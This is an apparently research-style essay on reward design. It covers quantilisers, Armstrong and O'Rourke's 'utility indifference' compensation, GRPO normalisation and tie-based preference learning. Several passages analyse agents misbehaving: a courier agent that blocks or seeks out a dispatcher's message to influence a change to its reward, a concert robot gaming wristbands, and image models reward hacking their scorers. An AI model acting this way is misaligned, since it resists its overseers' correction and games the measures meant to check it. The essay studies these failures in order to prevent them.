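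The limit applies to each draw. A courier that quantilises every delivery separately with q = 0.5 can double a route's probability each time, making a particular series of ten deliveries up to 1,024 times as likely as with human couriers. Drawing a whole policy once keeps the factor at 2 for the whole series. Separate draws can also break a rule that links the deliveries, such as the one against taking B twice.

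*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) combines a cut-off with random choice for an agent that observes false rewards in some states. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches the cut-off, and stays there. If one state in a hundred is corrupt, the formula gives a cut-off of 0.9. A robot that sees inflated rewards only in the shower would head there if it maximised observed reward, but with this method it would probably end up somewhere else, provided that many other places also have high rewards. If the agent can reach any state and stay there, its average loss approaches zero as the share of corrupt states falls.

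*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe. But it also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from and how the designer should choose the acceptable level of risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilising agent also has no particular reason to keep quantilising when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

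Raising q also has a drawback if the people whose behaviour forms the base distribution sometimes break the rule. In the courier's case, BB makes up the worst 20% of human behaviour, so a quantiliser never chooses it at q = 0.8 but chooses it on about 11% of days at q = 0.9. To make the top fraction match the acceptable set, the designer has to know how often people do something unacceptable.

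## How a reward maximiser responds to small remaining differences

A designer sometimes wants an agent to be indifferent between two outcomes, such as someone changing its reward function or leaving it alone. One approach is to make the two outcomes exactly equal in value. The agent can then remain an ordinary maximiser, because it gains nothing by favouring either one. But an exact maximiser acts on any difference in value, so even a small error in making the outcomes equal gives it a reason to favour one of them.

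### Compensating an agent for a change of reward

Stuart Armstrong proposed this kind of method in 2010 under the name "utility indifference". Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe five versions. In one of them, the agent should maximise a reward function R up to time t and a different one, R′, afterwards. Just after the change, it receives a single extra reward:

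C = V\*(R) − V(R′, π_A)

V\*(R) is the most the agent could have expected under R if nothing had changed, and V(R′, π_A) is what it expects under R′ when it follows its own policy, π_A.

Suppose the courier expects a reward of 10.0 from the rest of the day's deliveries. At noon a dispatcher may switch it to a reward for quiet driving, from which it expects 6.0. Without compensation, the switch would lower its expected reward by 4.0, so it would have a reason to avoid the dispatcher. With compensation of C = 10.0 − 6.0 = 4.0, it expects 10.0 either way. It also can't gain by preparing for the switch. If it spent the morning finding quiet streets and raised the 6.0 to 8.0, the compensation would fall to 2.0 and the total would still be 10.0.

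Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if the reward changes from R to R′ at a fixed time, the agent acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ after it. Before the change, the compensation cancels whatever the agent expects from R′, leaving V\*(R), which an agent that cared only about R would maximise. After the change, the agent already has the compensation, so only R′ can affect its choices.

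The proof assumes that the agent knows how the world works and uses that knowledge. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that if the agent's beliefs are wrong, the designer must calculate the compensation from those beliefs, not the truth. That could be difficult if the agent is still learning. If the designer expects the courier to earn 6.0 from quiet driving and the courier expects 6.3, a payment of 4.0 makes the switch worth 10.3 to the courier.

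### An error of 0.01

Suppose the designer gives 4.01 instead of 4.00. The switch is now worth 10.01 to the courier, against 10.00 for carrying on. If driving past the dispatcher's office raises the chance of a switch from 10% to 90%, that route adds 0.008 to the courier's expected reward. An exact maximiser will take it every time if the alternatives are otherwise equal, and will accept a detour that reduces its reward by less than 0.008. If the designer gives 3.99, the courier will avoid the office just as reliably.

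The size of the error limits how much reward the courier will give up to influence the dispatcher, so a small error is less worrying if influence requires a large sacrifice. But if the courier can block the dispatcher's message without losing any reward, a shortfall of 0.01 in its reward is reason enough to do it. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect indifference to persist even in an agent much more capable than the people controlling it. This is plausible when the rewards are exactly equal, but if they differ slightly, a more capable agent will probably find more ways to act on the error while giving up little reward.

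Their own example shows how little error it can take. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to adults and later serves drinks. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for asking for identification. A human checks 1% of the time, and the robot loses 1 if the check finds that it got a wristband wrong. Half the people are adults, and appearance correctly indicates a person's age two thirds of the time.

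A robot that maximises total reward gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. This earns an average of 0.99 per person, while judging by appearance earns about 0.50. The designer can prevent this by rewarding only accuracy at the door, then switching to the reward for drinks, with a compensation that cancels the reward the robot expects from drinks.

Suppose the compensation cancels only 99% of that expected reward. Giving a wristband to someone who looks too young raises the expected penalty by 1/300, or about 0.0033. It also makes the person 99 percentage points more likely to have a wristband at the bar, which raises the uncancelled reward by 0.0099. The robot therefore goes back to giving everyone a wristband, as it would whenever the compensation falls short by more than about 0.34%.

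Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest leaving a small fraction ε of the new reward uncancelled, because an agent with exact compensation would lose nothing by deleting the compensation, and a small imbalance would make the arrangement more stable. They think the agent would probably still behave as their theorem describes. In the wristband example, this is true only if ε is below about 0.0034.

### Would a threshold absorb the error?

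A threshold seems well suited to this problem. The compensation is meant to make the gap zero, which is where a maximiser's choice flips. An agent with a threshold δ instead ignores a range of gaps centred on zero. A courier with a threshold of 0.15 would ignore compensation that was 0.01 too high or too low, so it would have no reason to seek out or avoid the dispatcher.

The drawback of a threshold is that it ignores all small differences, whatever they represent. With a threshold of 0.01, the concert robot no longer hands out wristbands for the sake of drinks. But its reason for judging people's ages is a difference of only 0.0033 in the expected penalty, so it ignores that too. It is indifferent between giving and withholding a wristband, so if its program lists "give" first, it will still give one to everyone.

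The designer could raise the penalty for a wrong wristband from 1 to 100, making the difference about 0.33. The robot would then judge by appearance despite an error of 0.0099. But an exact maximiser would do the same, provided that the larger penalty didn't also increase the error. A threshold is useful mainly where the agent's other reasons are weak or absent, as when the courier chooses between two equally good streets.

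Errors can also add up to more than the threshold. If the dispatcher may switch the courier every day and overcompensates by 0.01 each time, a year of daily switches is worth up to 3.65 to the courier. A courier that compares yearly plans will notice this. One that compares single days won't, but because it judges each day separately, it can also slowly accumulate losses.

A threshold also interferes with the remedy of leaving a fraction ε uncancelled. The imbalance now has to exceed δ to give the courier a reason to keep the compensation, and an imbalance that large can affect the courier's other choices. Even with a perfect threshold, the courier would have no motive to help the dispatcher contact it. Armstrong and O'Rourke hope that later research will go beyond indifference to agents that actively help people correct the agents' rewards.

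### A training method that enlarges small gaps

The courier and the concert robot maximise rewards they already know. Language and image models instead learn from rewards during training, and the training method determines how strongly a small difference in reward affects them. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can give a difference of 0.01 the same effect as a difference of 1.

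Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 in work on mathematical reasoning. The model produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, and a scorer gives each output i a reward Rᵢ. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each output:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ

Here μ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures their spread. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Larger advantages produce larger changes, within limits that keep any single update from being too large.

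Suppose four outputs have rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71. The mean is 0.705 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. Rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1 give the same advantages.

| Rewards in the group | Standard deviation | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | −1, +1, −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 |
| 0.70, 0.71, 0.70, 0.71 | 0.005 | −1, +1, −1, +1 | −0.005, +0.005, −0.005, +0.005 |
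| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0 | none | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 | 0.218 | −1.73, +0.56, +0.56, +0.61 | −0.378, +0.123, +0.123, +0.133 |

An exact tie has no effect on the model, but even the slightest difference has a full effect, ignoring any small constant that a program adds to avoid dividing by zero. By Skalse and Abate's argument about scale, the effect has to jump somewhere, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages. GRPO doesn't enlarge every small gap, though. In the last row, one output is much worse than the rest, so a difference of 0.01 between two others hardly matters.

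### Higher scores and worse images

A scorer often gives nearly equal scores to similar images made from the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation of those scores turns small differences into large advantages, which *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls "illusory". The paper argues that this makes the image model optimise for tiny differences in score, including those caused by flaws in the scorer. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the quality it was supposed to measure falls.

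Researchers trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt, using several scorers. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2 gave closer scores to the images for each prompt, and its problem appeared sooner. This fits the explanation, although two scorers can differ in many other ways.

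Their remedy is to compare every pair of images in a group and use each image's win rate as its reward. In the main version, a separate model judges the pairs. In a control version, UnifiedReward's scores determine which image wins. The table gives the results on UniGenBench, a test that Wang and colleagues built to measure how well images match their prompts.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench score |
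|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training is more stable mainly because it compares images instead of maximising a score. They report that using win rates based on UnifiedReward's scores greatly reduced the dark drift. On the benchmark, however, switching to win rates accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained over training on UnifiedReward scores, and the rest came with the new judge.

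It is also unclear whether win rates stop GRPO from enlarging small gaps. Wang and colleagues say win rates help because they are more spread out than scores, but GRPO divides by the spread in both cases. Scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71 give win rates of 0, 2/3, 0 and 2/3, and both sets produce advantages of −1, +1, −1 and +1. Win rates can also enlarge the smallest gaps more than scores do. Scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.750 give advantages of −0.62, −0.58, −0.53 and 1.73, whereas their win rates give −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

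The remedy may still work because a judge that sees two images side by side orders them more reliably. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the benchmark score fell only to 67.92. But random reversals tend to cancel out over many prompts, so the test gives little evidence about a judge with a consistent bias, such as a preference for darker images, which would push the model in the same direction every time.

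A judge that could declare ties would solve part of the problem. If the judge treated any gap up to 0.02 as a tie, and each tie counted as half a win, the images scoring 0.70 and 0.71 would all have a win rate of 0.5. Their advantages would then be zero, so the model would not learn from a difference that was probably meaningless.

### Right and wrong answers

In mathematics, the scorer often checks only whether the final answer is right, so the reward is either 1 or 0 and there are no near-equal scores. If p is the share of right answers in a group, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)), which is small only when nearly every answer is right or nearly every answer is wrong. A right answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one among eight, compared with 1 if four of the eight are right.

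*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation biases training towards questions that are very easy or very hard. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by response length. In the paper's tests, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. These results are weak evidence about the division by standard deviation, because both divisions were removed together and the length term is the more obvious explanation for the shorter answers.

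Without the division, questions still have unequal influence. *DisCO* (2025) shows that each question then has a weight of p(1 − p), which is largest when the model is right half the time. By this measure, a question with four right answers out of eight counts 2.3 times as much as a question with one. With the division, the weight is √(p(1 − p)) and the ratio is 1.5. GRPO therefore gives very easy and very hard questions more relative weight than Dr. GRPO does, but still less than it gives questions of medium difficulty.

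If the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, the advantages are zero with or without the division. *DAPO* (2025) keeps the division but discards these questions and samples others until the batch is full. The share of questions that the model always answers correctly grows during training, so without this step fewer and fewer questions in each batch would have any effect. With a model of 32 billion parameters, plain GRPO scored 30 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Four other changes raised the score to 42, and discarding the questions with zero advantages raised it to 50. The last gain might have been different if the changes had been added in another order.

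DAPO also subtracts a penalty for overlong answers, which can create near-ties. The penalty rises from 0 to 1 over the 4,096 tokens, or pieces of words, beyond a limit of 16,384. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are right, but one is 41 tokens over the limit and loses 0.01. GRPO would give that answer an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer among the 16. DAPO avoids this because it decides which groups to keep by counting right answers, and it discards a group in which every answer is right. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes the same step as ensuring that the answers to each question have distinct rewards, but taken literally, that rule would keep this group.

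Designers can also turn near-ties into exact ties before training begins. In *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025), a model predicts a number, and any prediction within a tolerance of the true value counts as correct. Small differences between predictions within the tolerance therefore don't affect the reward, and if every prediction in a group is correct, the training algorithm, DAPO, discards the group. As with rounding, the drawback is that two almost equally good predictions can fall on opposite sides of an arbitrary cutoff.

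Experiments give conflicting results on whether dividing by the standard deviation helps when answers are simply right or wrong. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares dividing by each question's own standard deviation, dividing by a single global one, and not dividing at all. On a harder set of school mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 87.1%, 85.3% and 84.2% respectively. The order was the same on two other sets, but the results are averages of only three runs, which varied by more than a percentage point on the harder set. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) finds that the division generally made the final model worse on Countdown, a number puzzle. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the three methods in its title as different uses of the group's standard deviation. None of this settles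 how the division affects near-equal scores, since a right answer always scores a full point more than a wrong one.

### How small gaps can slow learning

Without the division, small gaps cause the opposite problem. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study language models that learn from a reward model, a scorer trained on people's preferences between outputs. Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues show that the variance of its rewards for a language model's outputs to the same prompt matters too. This variance equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two such outputs.

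"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance of the rewards raised to the power −1/3. If every gap between rewards shrinks to a tenth of its size, the variance falls to a hundredth and this lower bound becomes about 4.6 times larger. The paper also proves, in a simplified setting, that a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can be arbitrarily slower to learn from than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This is possible because the speed of learning depends on the gaps between rewards, which accuracy ignores by measuring only the order of the outputs.

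In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using several reward models. An existing reward model stood in for people's true preferences. They made one of the training reward models by squeezing the stand-in's rewards closer together without changing their order. They put all the training reward models on a common scale so that differences in variance wouldn't just reflect different units.

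| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on comparisons of the model's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on comparisons of other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| The stand-in for true preferences | 0.256 | 100% |
| The stand-in with its gaps squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The language model's performance, as measured by the stand-in, improved much more slowly with the squeezed scorer than with less accurate scorers, even though the squeezed scorer never ranked a pair wrongly. For the first couple of epochs, or passes through the training prompts, an imperfect scorer even worked better than the stand-in. After one epoch, the correlation between a scorer's variance and the improvement was 0.834, based on only a handful of scorers. Accuracy mattered more later, because progress with the imperfect scorers levelled off sooner and could reverse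 as the model began to exploit their mistakes.

The experiment used RLOO for training, which compares each output's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0.70 and 0.71 therefore have a hundredth of the effect of rewards of 0 and 1. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so both pairs would have the same effect. Liu and colleagues show that RLOO's advantages are the same as Dr. GRPO's except for a constant factor.

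The findings of Razin and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are therefore compatible. The division makes the model learn quickly rather than slowly from small gaps, whether or not the gaps mean anything. Enlarging the gaps should help with the squeezed scorer, because that scorer always ranks outputs correctly, but it does harm with a scorer that slightly overrates dark images.

Suppose one output really is better than another by 0.01, and the scorer's error on each output is random with a standard deviation of 0.005. The better output will get the higher score about 92% of the time. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.05, this falls to about 56%. In both cases, GRPO with a group of two gives the higher-scoring output an advantage of +1 and the other −1.

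The division doesn't remove every cause of slow learning. Razin and colleagues say that their conclusions apply to GRPO as well as RLOO, and one reason may be that reward variance can be low in two ways. All the gaps may be small, in which case the division enlarges them. Or the scorer may give the same reward to every output the model is likely to produce and a higher one to an output it almost never produces. Most groups will then be exact ties, with no gaps for the division to enlarge.

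### Setting a floor

A designer could treat the two kinds of group differently by having GRPO divide by the standard deviation or a fixed number σ₀, whichever is larger. With σ₀ = 0.05, rewards of 0 and 1 would still give advantages of −1 and +1, while rewards of 0.70 and 0.71 would give −0.1 and +0.1. Discarding every group with a spread below some threshold would be simpler, but a group just above the threshold would still get full-sized advantages.

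Either number has to be set in the units of a particular reward function, which GRPO's division otherwise makes irrelevant. The scorer's typical error is a sensible guide to its size, because smaller gaps are mostly noise. If the scorer gives the same output a slightly different score each time, the designer could estimate this error by scoring outputs repeatedly. But repetition wouldn't reveal a consistent bias towards dark images. A floor would slow the drift that such a bias causes without changing its direction.

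## Learning rewards from comparisons that include ties

A scorer that gives one image 0.70 and another 0.71 has usually learned its scale from people who compared outputs two at a time. Each comparison records which output the person preferred, but not by how much. When two outputs are about equally good, whoever collects the comparisons has to decide how to handle the pair, and that decision affects the learned reward function.

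### Fitting a reward to winners and losers

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that one option beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards. Let m be the winner's reward minus the loser's. Fitting the model means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded winners as probable as possible, which is the one that minimises the average of

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

The loss on a comparison is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the winner is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if the winner is behind by 2. A larger lead for the winner always lowers this loss, so a single comparison never limits the lead, but disagreement between comparisons does. If 60 people out of 100 prefer route A to route B, the total loss is lowest when A leads by ln(60/40), or 0.41.

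Developers of language models use this loss in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a separate reward model and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It defines the reward of a response as

r = β ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

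where the reference model is usually the language model before this training, and β sets how strongly training holds the model close to it. DPO puts the difference between two such rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss as m. With β = 0.1, a model that doubles the probability of the winning response and halves that of the losing one raises m from 0 to 0.14, which lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63.

### What to do with a tie

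Neither method can represent a judgement that two options are equal. Suppose that, of 100 dispatchers comparing routes A and B, 40 prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 call it a tie. The fitted reward gap between the routes depends on how the ties are treated.

| Treatment of the 40 ties | Votes for A and B | Fitted lead of A |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 40 and 20 | 0.69 |
| Count half for each route | 60 and 40 | 0.41 |
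| Force a choice, and everyone picks the quieter route, B | 40 and 60 | −0.41 |

Discarding the ties exaggerates the gap between A and B, because it removes the dispatchers who thought the gap was small. Forcing a choice can be worse. If the undecided dispatchers all use the same tie-breaking rule, that rule becomes part of the learned reward. Here it puts B ahead of A, although among dispatchers with a clear preference, twice as many chose A as chose B.

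Discarding ties can also lose an option's place in the ranking. Suppose a dispatcher with a threshold of 0.15 ties route A with B and B with C, but prefers A to C. Without the ties, the record contains no information about B, which could be the best route or the worst. If the record keeps both ties and counts each as half a win for each route, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by about 0.76 and B's exceeds C's by the same amount. The ties are intransitive, so no reward function can match all three judgements exactly, but the one that fits best still ranks the routes correctly.

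Another approach is to change the preference model so that it allows ties. *TODO* (2024) does this for DPO with a three-way model of preference. The paper compares its method with ordinary DPO on the language models Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, using new comparisons from the training source and a separate test set, Reward Bench. It argues that ties give a model more varied information to learn from and make it more accurate.

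That is plausible, but ordinary DPO can use much of the same information. In the Rao–Kupper model, which adds a threshold δ to Bradley–Terry, the probability of a tie is proportional to the product of the two options' chances of winning. The loss on a tie is therefore the sum of the losses for a win by each side, plus a constant. DPO computes almost the same loss if the pair appears in its data twice, once with each response as the winner. The threshold still makes some difference, since for the 100 dispatchers the Rao–Kupper model gives A a lead of 0.49, with a threshold of 0.90, whereas counting each tie as half a win gives 0.41.

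### Weight on features that only correlate with quality

Ties may also help stop reward models from rewarding features that don't determine quality. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* describes reward models that earn high scores by exploiting length, an agreeable tone or sycophancy, because these features correlate with people's preferences in the training data. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study how this happens and propose ties as a remedy. They call the features that determine quality causal and the others spurious.

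Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers and care only about quality. The better answer leads by 1 unit of quality in half the pairs and by 3 units in the rest. At both gaps, the better answer is one unit longer in 90% of pairs and one unit shorter in 10%, and annotators pick it 60% of the time. A reward model scores each answer with weight a on quality and weight b on length.

When the fitted gaps are small, the best weights approximately solve a pair of linear equations. Moya and colleagues derive the general form, which for this example (with β = 1) is

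5a + 1.6b = 0.8

1.6a + b = 0.32

The 5 is the average squared difference in quality, the 1 is the average squared difference in length, and the 1.6 is the average product of the two differences. The right-hand sides are twice the winner's average lead, which is 0.4 in quality and 0.16 in length. The solution is a ≈ 0.12 and b ≈ 0.13.

The reward model therefore gives length slightly more weight than quality, although no annotator considered length. It ranks a pair wrongly only when the better answer has the smaller lead in quality and is also shorter, so it ranks 95% of pairs correctly. If the better answer is later the shorter one in 90% of pairs, the model's accuracy falls to 55%. Training on more data from the original source would only make the estimates of the same two weights more precise. Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which one part of the loss after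 such a change shrinks as the amount of data grows and another part doesn't.

Adding length improves the model's fit here because the annotators are no more reliable about large gaps in quality than about small ones. A model that weighted only quality would predict too much agreement on the large gaps or too little on the small ones, whereas the difference in length is usually the same for both.

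By the same explanation, the result fails if annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with quality as the only feature, so that their reliability grows with the quality gap exactly as the model specifies. The best value of b is then zero, however closely length tracks quality. Moya and colleagues prove that spurious features "generically" get some weight, which allows for exceptions such as this one. This exception is important because many people would take it as the natural description of an ideal annotator. Real annotators probably don't fit it exactly, and the weight length gets in practice depends on how they depart from it.

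Training can also stop before it reaches the best weights. The first steps of DPO change each feature's weight in proportion to how much more of that feature the preferred answers have, on average, than the rejected ones. If longer answers are preferred more often, the weight on length increases immediately, even where further training would have removed it.

### Labelling a tie both ways

The remedy of Moya and colleagues, tie training, leaves the DPO loss as it is and adds pairs of equally good responses to the data. The winner of each pair is chosen by a coin toss. On average, this has the same effect as including the pair once with each response as the winner, so the average loss on a tie is

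½ ln(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ ln(1 + e^m)

Here m is the reward gap between the two responses, in either direction. The table shows this loss and its slope, which measures how strongly training pushes the gap towards zero.

| Gap m | Loss | Push towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2.02 | 0.48 |

The two labels cancel only when the reward gap m is zero. At m = 2, a label that agrees with the model's ranking produces a gradient of only 0.12 towards a wider gap, because the model already assigns that result a probability of 0.88. A label that disagrees produces a gradient of 0.88 towards a narrower gap. The average is a gradient of 0.38 towards zero.

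If two responses have the same quality, any gap between their rewards can come only from spurious features, so closing the gap reduces the weight on those features. In the example, suppose ties make up 30% of the data and the two responses in each tie differ by one unit of length. Ties add nothing to the winner's average lead in quality or length, and their difference in quality is zero, so only the coefficient of b in the second equation changes, from 1 to about 1.43. The weight on length falls from 0.13 to 0.07, and the weight on quality rises from 0.12 to 0.14. The reward model now ranks every pair correctly, even after the correlation reverses.

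Ties with larger differences in length would reduce the weight further. Moya and colleagues give an upper limit on the spurious weight for a simple case in which both ties and ordinary pairs vary equally along every spurious feature. If the spurious differences in ties have five times the variance of those in ordinary pairs, making 30% of the data ties cuts the spurious weight to at most about a third. Training only on ties would remove it altogether, but the model would then not learn to score better answers higher.

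The designer does not have to know which features are spurious, because ties tend to shrink the weight on any feature that differs between the tied options, including one that nobody has thought of. Ties do not directly affect the weight on a feature that never differs between tied options, but that weight can still change as training adjusts the others, as the weight on quality did in the example.

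The tied answers don't have to be exactly equal in quality either. If their quality differed by 0.3 in a random direction, the coefficient of a in the first equation would rise only from 5 to 5.04. Moya and colleagues tested near-ties in a linear model where the spurious differences had 50 times the variance of the causal ones. The spurious weights still fell sharply as the share of ties grew, and the causal weights moved towards the values they would have had without spurious features. But as the differences in quality get larger, near-ties increasingly reduce the weight on quality too.

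### Hotels and hidden shortcuts

In their main test on a language model, Moya and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two invented hotels. Which hotel was better depended on price, distance, star rating and the amenities the user needed. Seven other attributes, including street number, building age and lobby size, were irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in training. The model learned from 5,000 comparisons in which the better hotel always won.

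Most of the experiments added enough near-ties to make up 30% of the data. In an informative tie, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best values for the irrelevant attributes and the other had the worst. In an uninformative tie, these attributes followed quality, so two hotels of nearly equal quality also had similar irrelevant attributes. The table gives the accuracy on new pairs when the correlation between these attributes and quality stayed the same, disappeared or reversed.

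| Training data | Same | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Mixture, 10% of ties informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| Mixture, 25% of ties informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| Informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy by more than 22 percentage points when the correlation reversed, at no cost when it stayed the same. The models with ties also saw more data, but that can't explain the ten-point advantage of informative ties over the same number of uninformative ones. When the correlation disappeared, the informative ties had no such advantage. A likely reason is that random attributes can differ greatly between two hotels of similar quality, so even a small remaining weight on them can change the choice. (The 74.0% may be slightly wrong, because the paper also gives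 74.5% and 77.8% for the cases where the first or the second hotel was better, and the overall figure should lie between them.)

In a separate series of runs, accuracy on reversed correlations rose from 64.1% with no ties to about 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the data, and to 86.4% when they made up half. About half of this gain therefore came from the first 10% of ties. The standard deviation over five runs also fell, from 2.9 to 0.9 percentage points.

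The hotel experiment does not test the claim about unlimited data. Training made only one pass through 5,000 comparisons, so the model could have relied on the irrelevant attributes because training stopped early.

In an experiment with a smaller neural network, a fixed random network scrambled the causal and spurious features before the reward model saw them, so the model could not simply read off either kind. Without ties, its accuracy when the spurious correlations were reversed stayed at about 25% as the data grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. That is worse than guessing, because the model relied on spurious features that now predicted the wrong answer. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%, though ties helped little in the smallest datasets.

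Moya and colleagues also measured how much more accurate the network was when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they disagreed. Including ties reduced this gap from about 70 percentage points to about 45, so the network still relied heavily on the spurious features. They also changed only the spurious features of an input and measured how much its reward changed. The reward would stay the same if the model scored equally good inputs equally. The change in reward shrank sharply as the share of ties grew, but it did not disappear.

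The shortcut was especially useful to this network. Judging by the settings, one spurious feature tracked quality with much less noise than the causal features did, so it provided information unavailable elsewhere. The settings also list ties with identical causal features, although the description of the experiment refers to near-ties, so the linear model and the hotel results are better evidence that near-ties suffice.

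### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties are much more useful for training than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) start with a model trained only on ordinary comparisons and ask which ties would most reduce its reliance on spurious features. If the model already gives both responses in a tie the same reward (m = 0), training on that tie doesn't change the model.

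The most informed ranking estimates each tie's influence by multiplying the strength of its push by a measure of whether the push reduces spurious reliance once the other weights have adjusted. This measure can be negative. DPO refits all the weights together, so a tie can reduce the model's reliance on one spurious feature and increase its reliance on others by more. The estimate requires the gradient of the loss on each tie, an approximation of the loss function's curvature, and a held-out set of ties on which to measure reliance.

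A method that takes less computation ranks ties by the absolute size of the gap m, which requires only running the trained and reference models on each response. This works best if large gaps tend to come from the features the model relies on most. *Selective Tie Learning* proves that, if the spurious differences follow a particular normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m tanh(m/2). A tie with a gap of 2 then has about 12 times the expected benefit of one with a gap of 0.5. Among methods that use only the gaps, ranking by size gives the largest expected benefit, at least while the ties have a small total weight in training.

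The experiments compared choosing ties by this ranking with choosing them at random. Each row of the table lists a number of ties chosen by gap and a larger number chosen at random that gave no better accuracy on reversed correlations.

| Task | Ties chosen by gap | Random ties that did no better |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | about 300 |
| Neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Hotels (Llama-3.2-1B) | 300 | 750 |
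| Emojis (Llama-3.2-1B) | 500 | 750 |

In the emoji task, the safer of two responses always won. It usually contained more emojis than the other response in training and fewer in the test. The ties paired the safe response with a copy of itself without emojis. With 500 ties, ranking by gap reached 68.4% on emojis and 92.1% on hotels, against 59.3% and 74.6% for random choice. Ranking by gap closely matched the influence ranking on hotels and did better on emojis, which suggests that the influence ranking's extra computation may not be worthwhile.

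The method reduces the number of ties needed, but not necessarily the total work. It first trains a model without ties, then scores every candidate, and in these experiments it then trained a new model from the original starting point. The benefit is clearest when tied pairs take a lot of work to check. Selection can't reduce the work of collecting them, because the candidates have to exist before the model can rank them. The advantage disappears as the selected set approaches the whole pool.

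### When the judge is wrong about a tie

In all of these experiments, the researchers could construct ties because they knew, or controlled, what made an option better. They also knew which features would later change. The language model had only about a billion parameters, and the theory covers models that weigh fixed features and change little during training. The improvements on hotels suggest that the mechanism extends beyond linear models, but it is unclear how large the improvements would be for a much larger model trained on ordinary human judgements.

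With human judgements, the hardest step is finding pairs that really are equal. Random mistakes do limited harm because they act like near-ties and mainly reduce the weight on quality. Consistent mistakes are more serious because training on ties can remove the weight on features the judge ignores, but not the judge's own bias. Suppose the judge is impressed by length and calls two answers equal when one is half a unit better and the other is one unit longer. Labelling such pairs both ways trains the reward model to value one unit of length as much as half a unit of quality. In the earlier example, making 30% of the data ties of this kind reduces the weight on length only to 0.10, instead of 0.07. Adding more of these ties never brings the weight on length below half the weight on quality.

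A judge's mistakes can also lead to the wrong ties being selected. Suppose the judge overlooks an error and calls two answers of the same length equal, although one is better by 3 units of quality. The reward model trained without ties gives this pair a gap of 0.35, compared with 0.13 for a genuine tie that differs by one unit of length. Ranking by gap would select the false tie first, and training on it would reduce the model's weight on quality. Ranking by influence should put the false tie near the bottom, because reducing the weight on quality makes the model rely more on length. However, this works only if the held-out ties are genuine.

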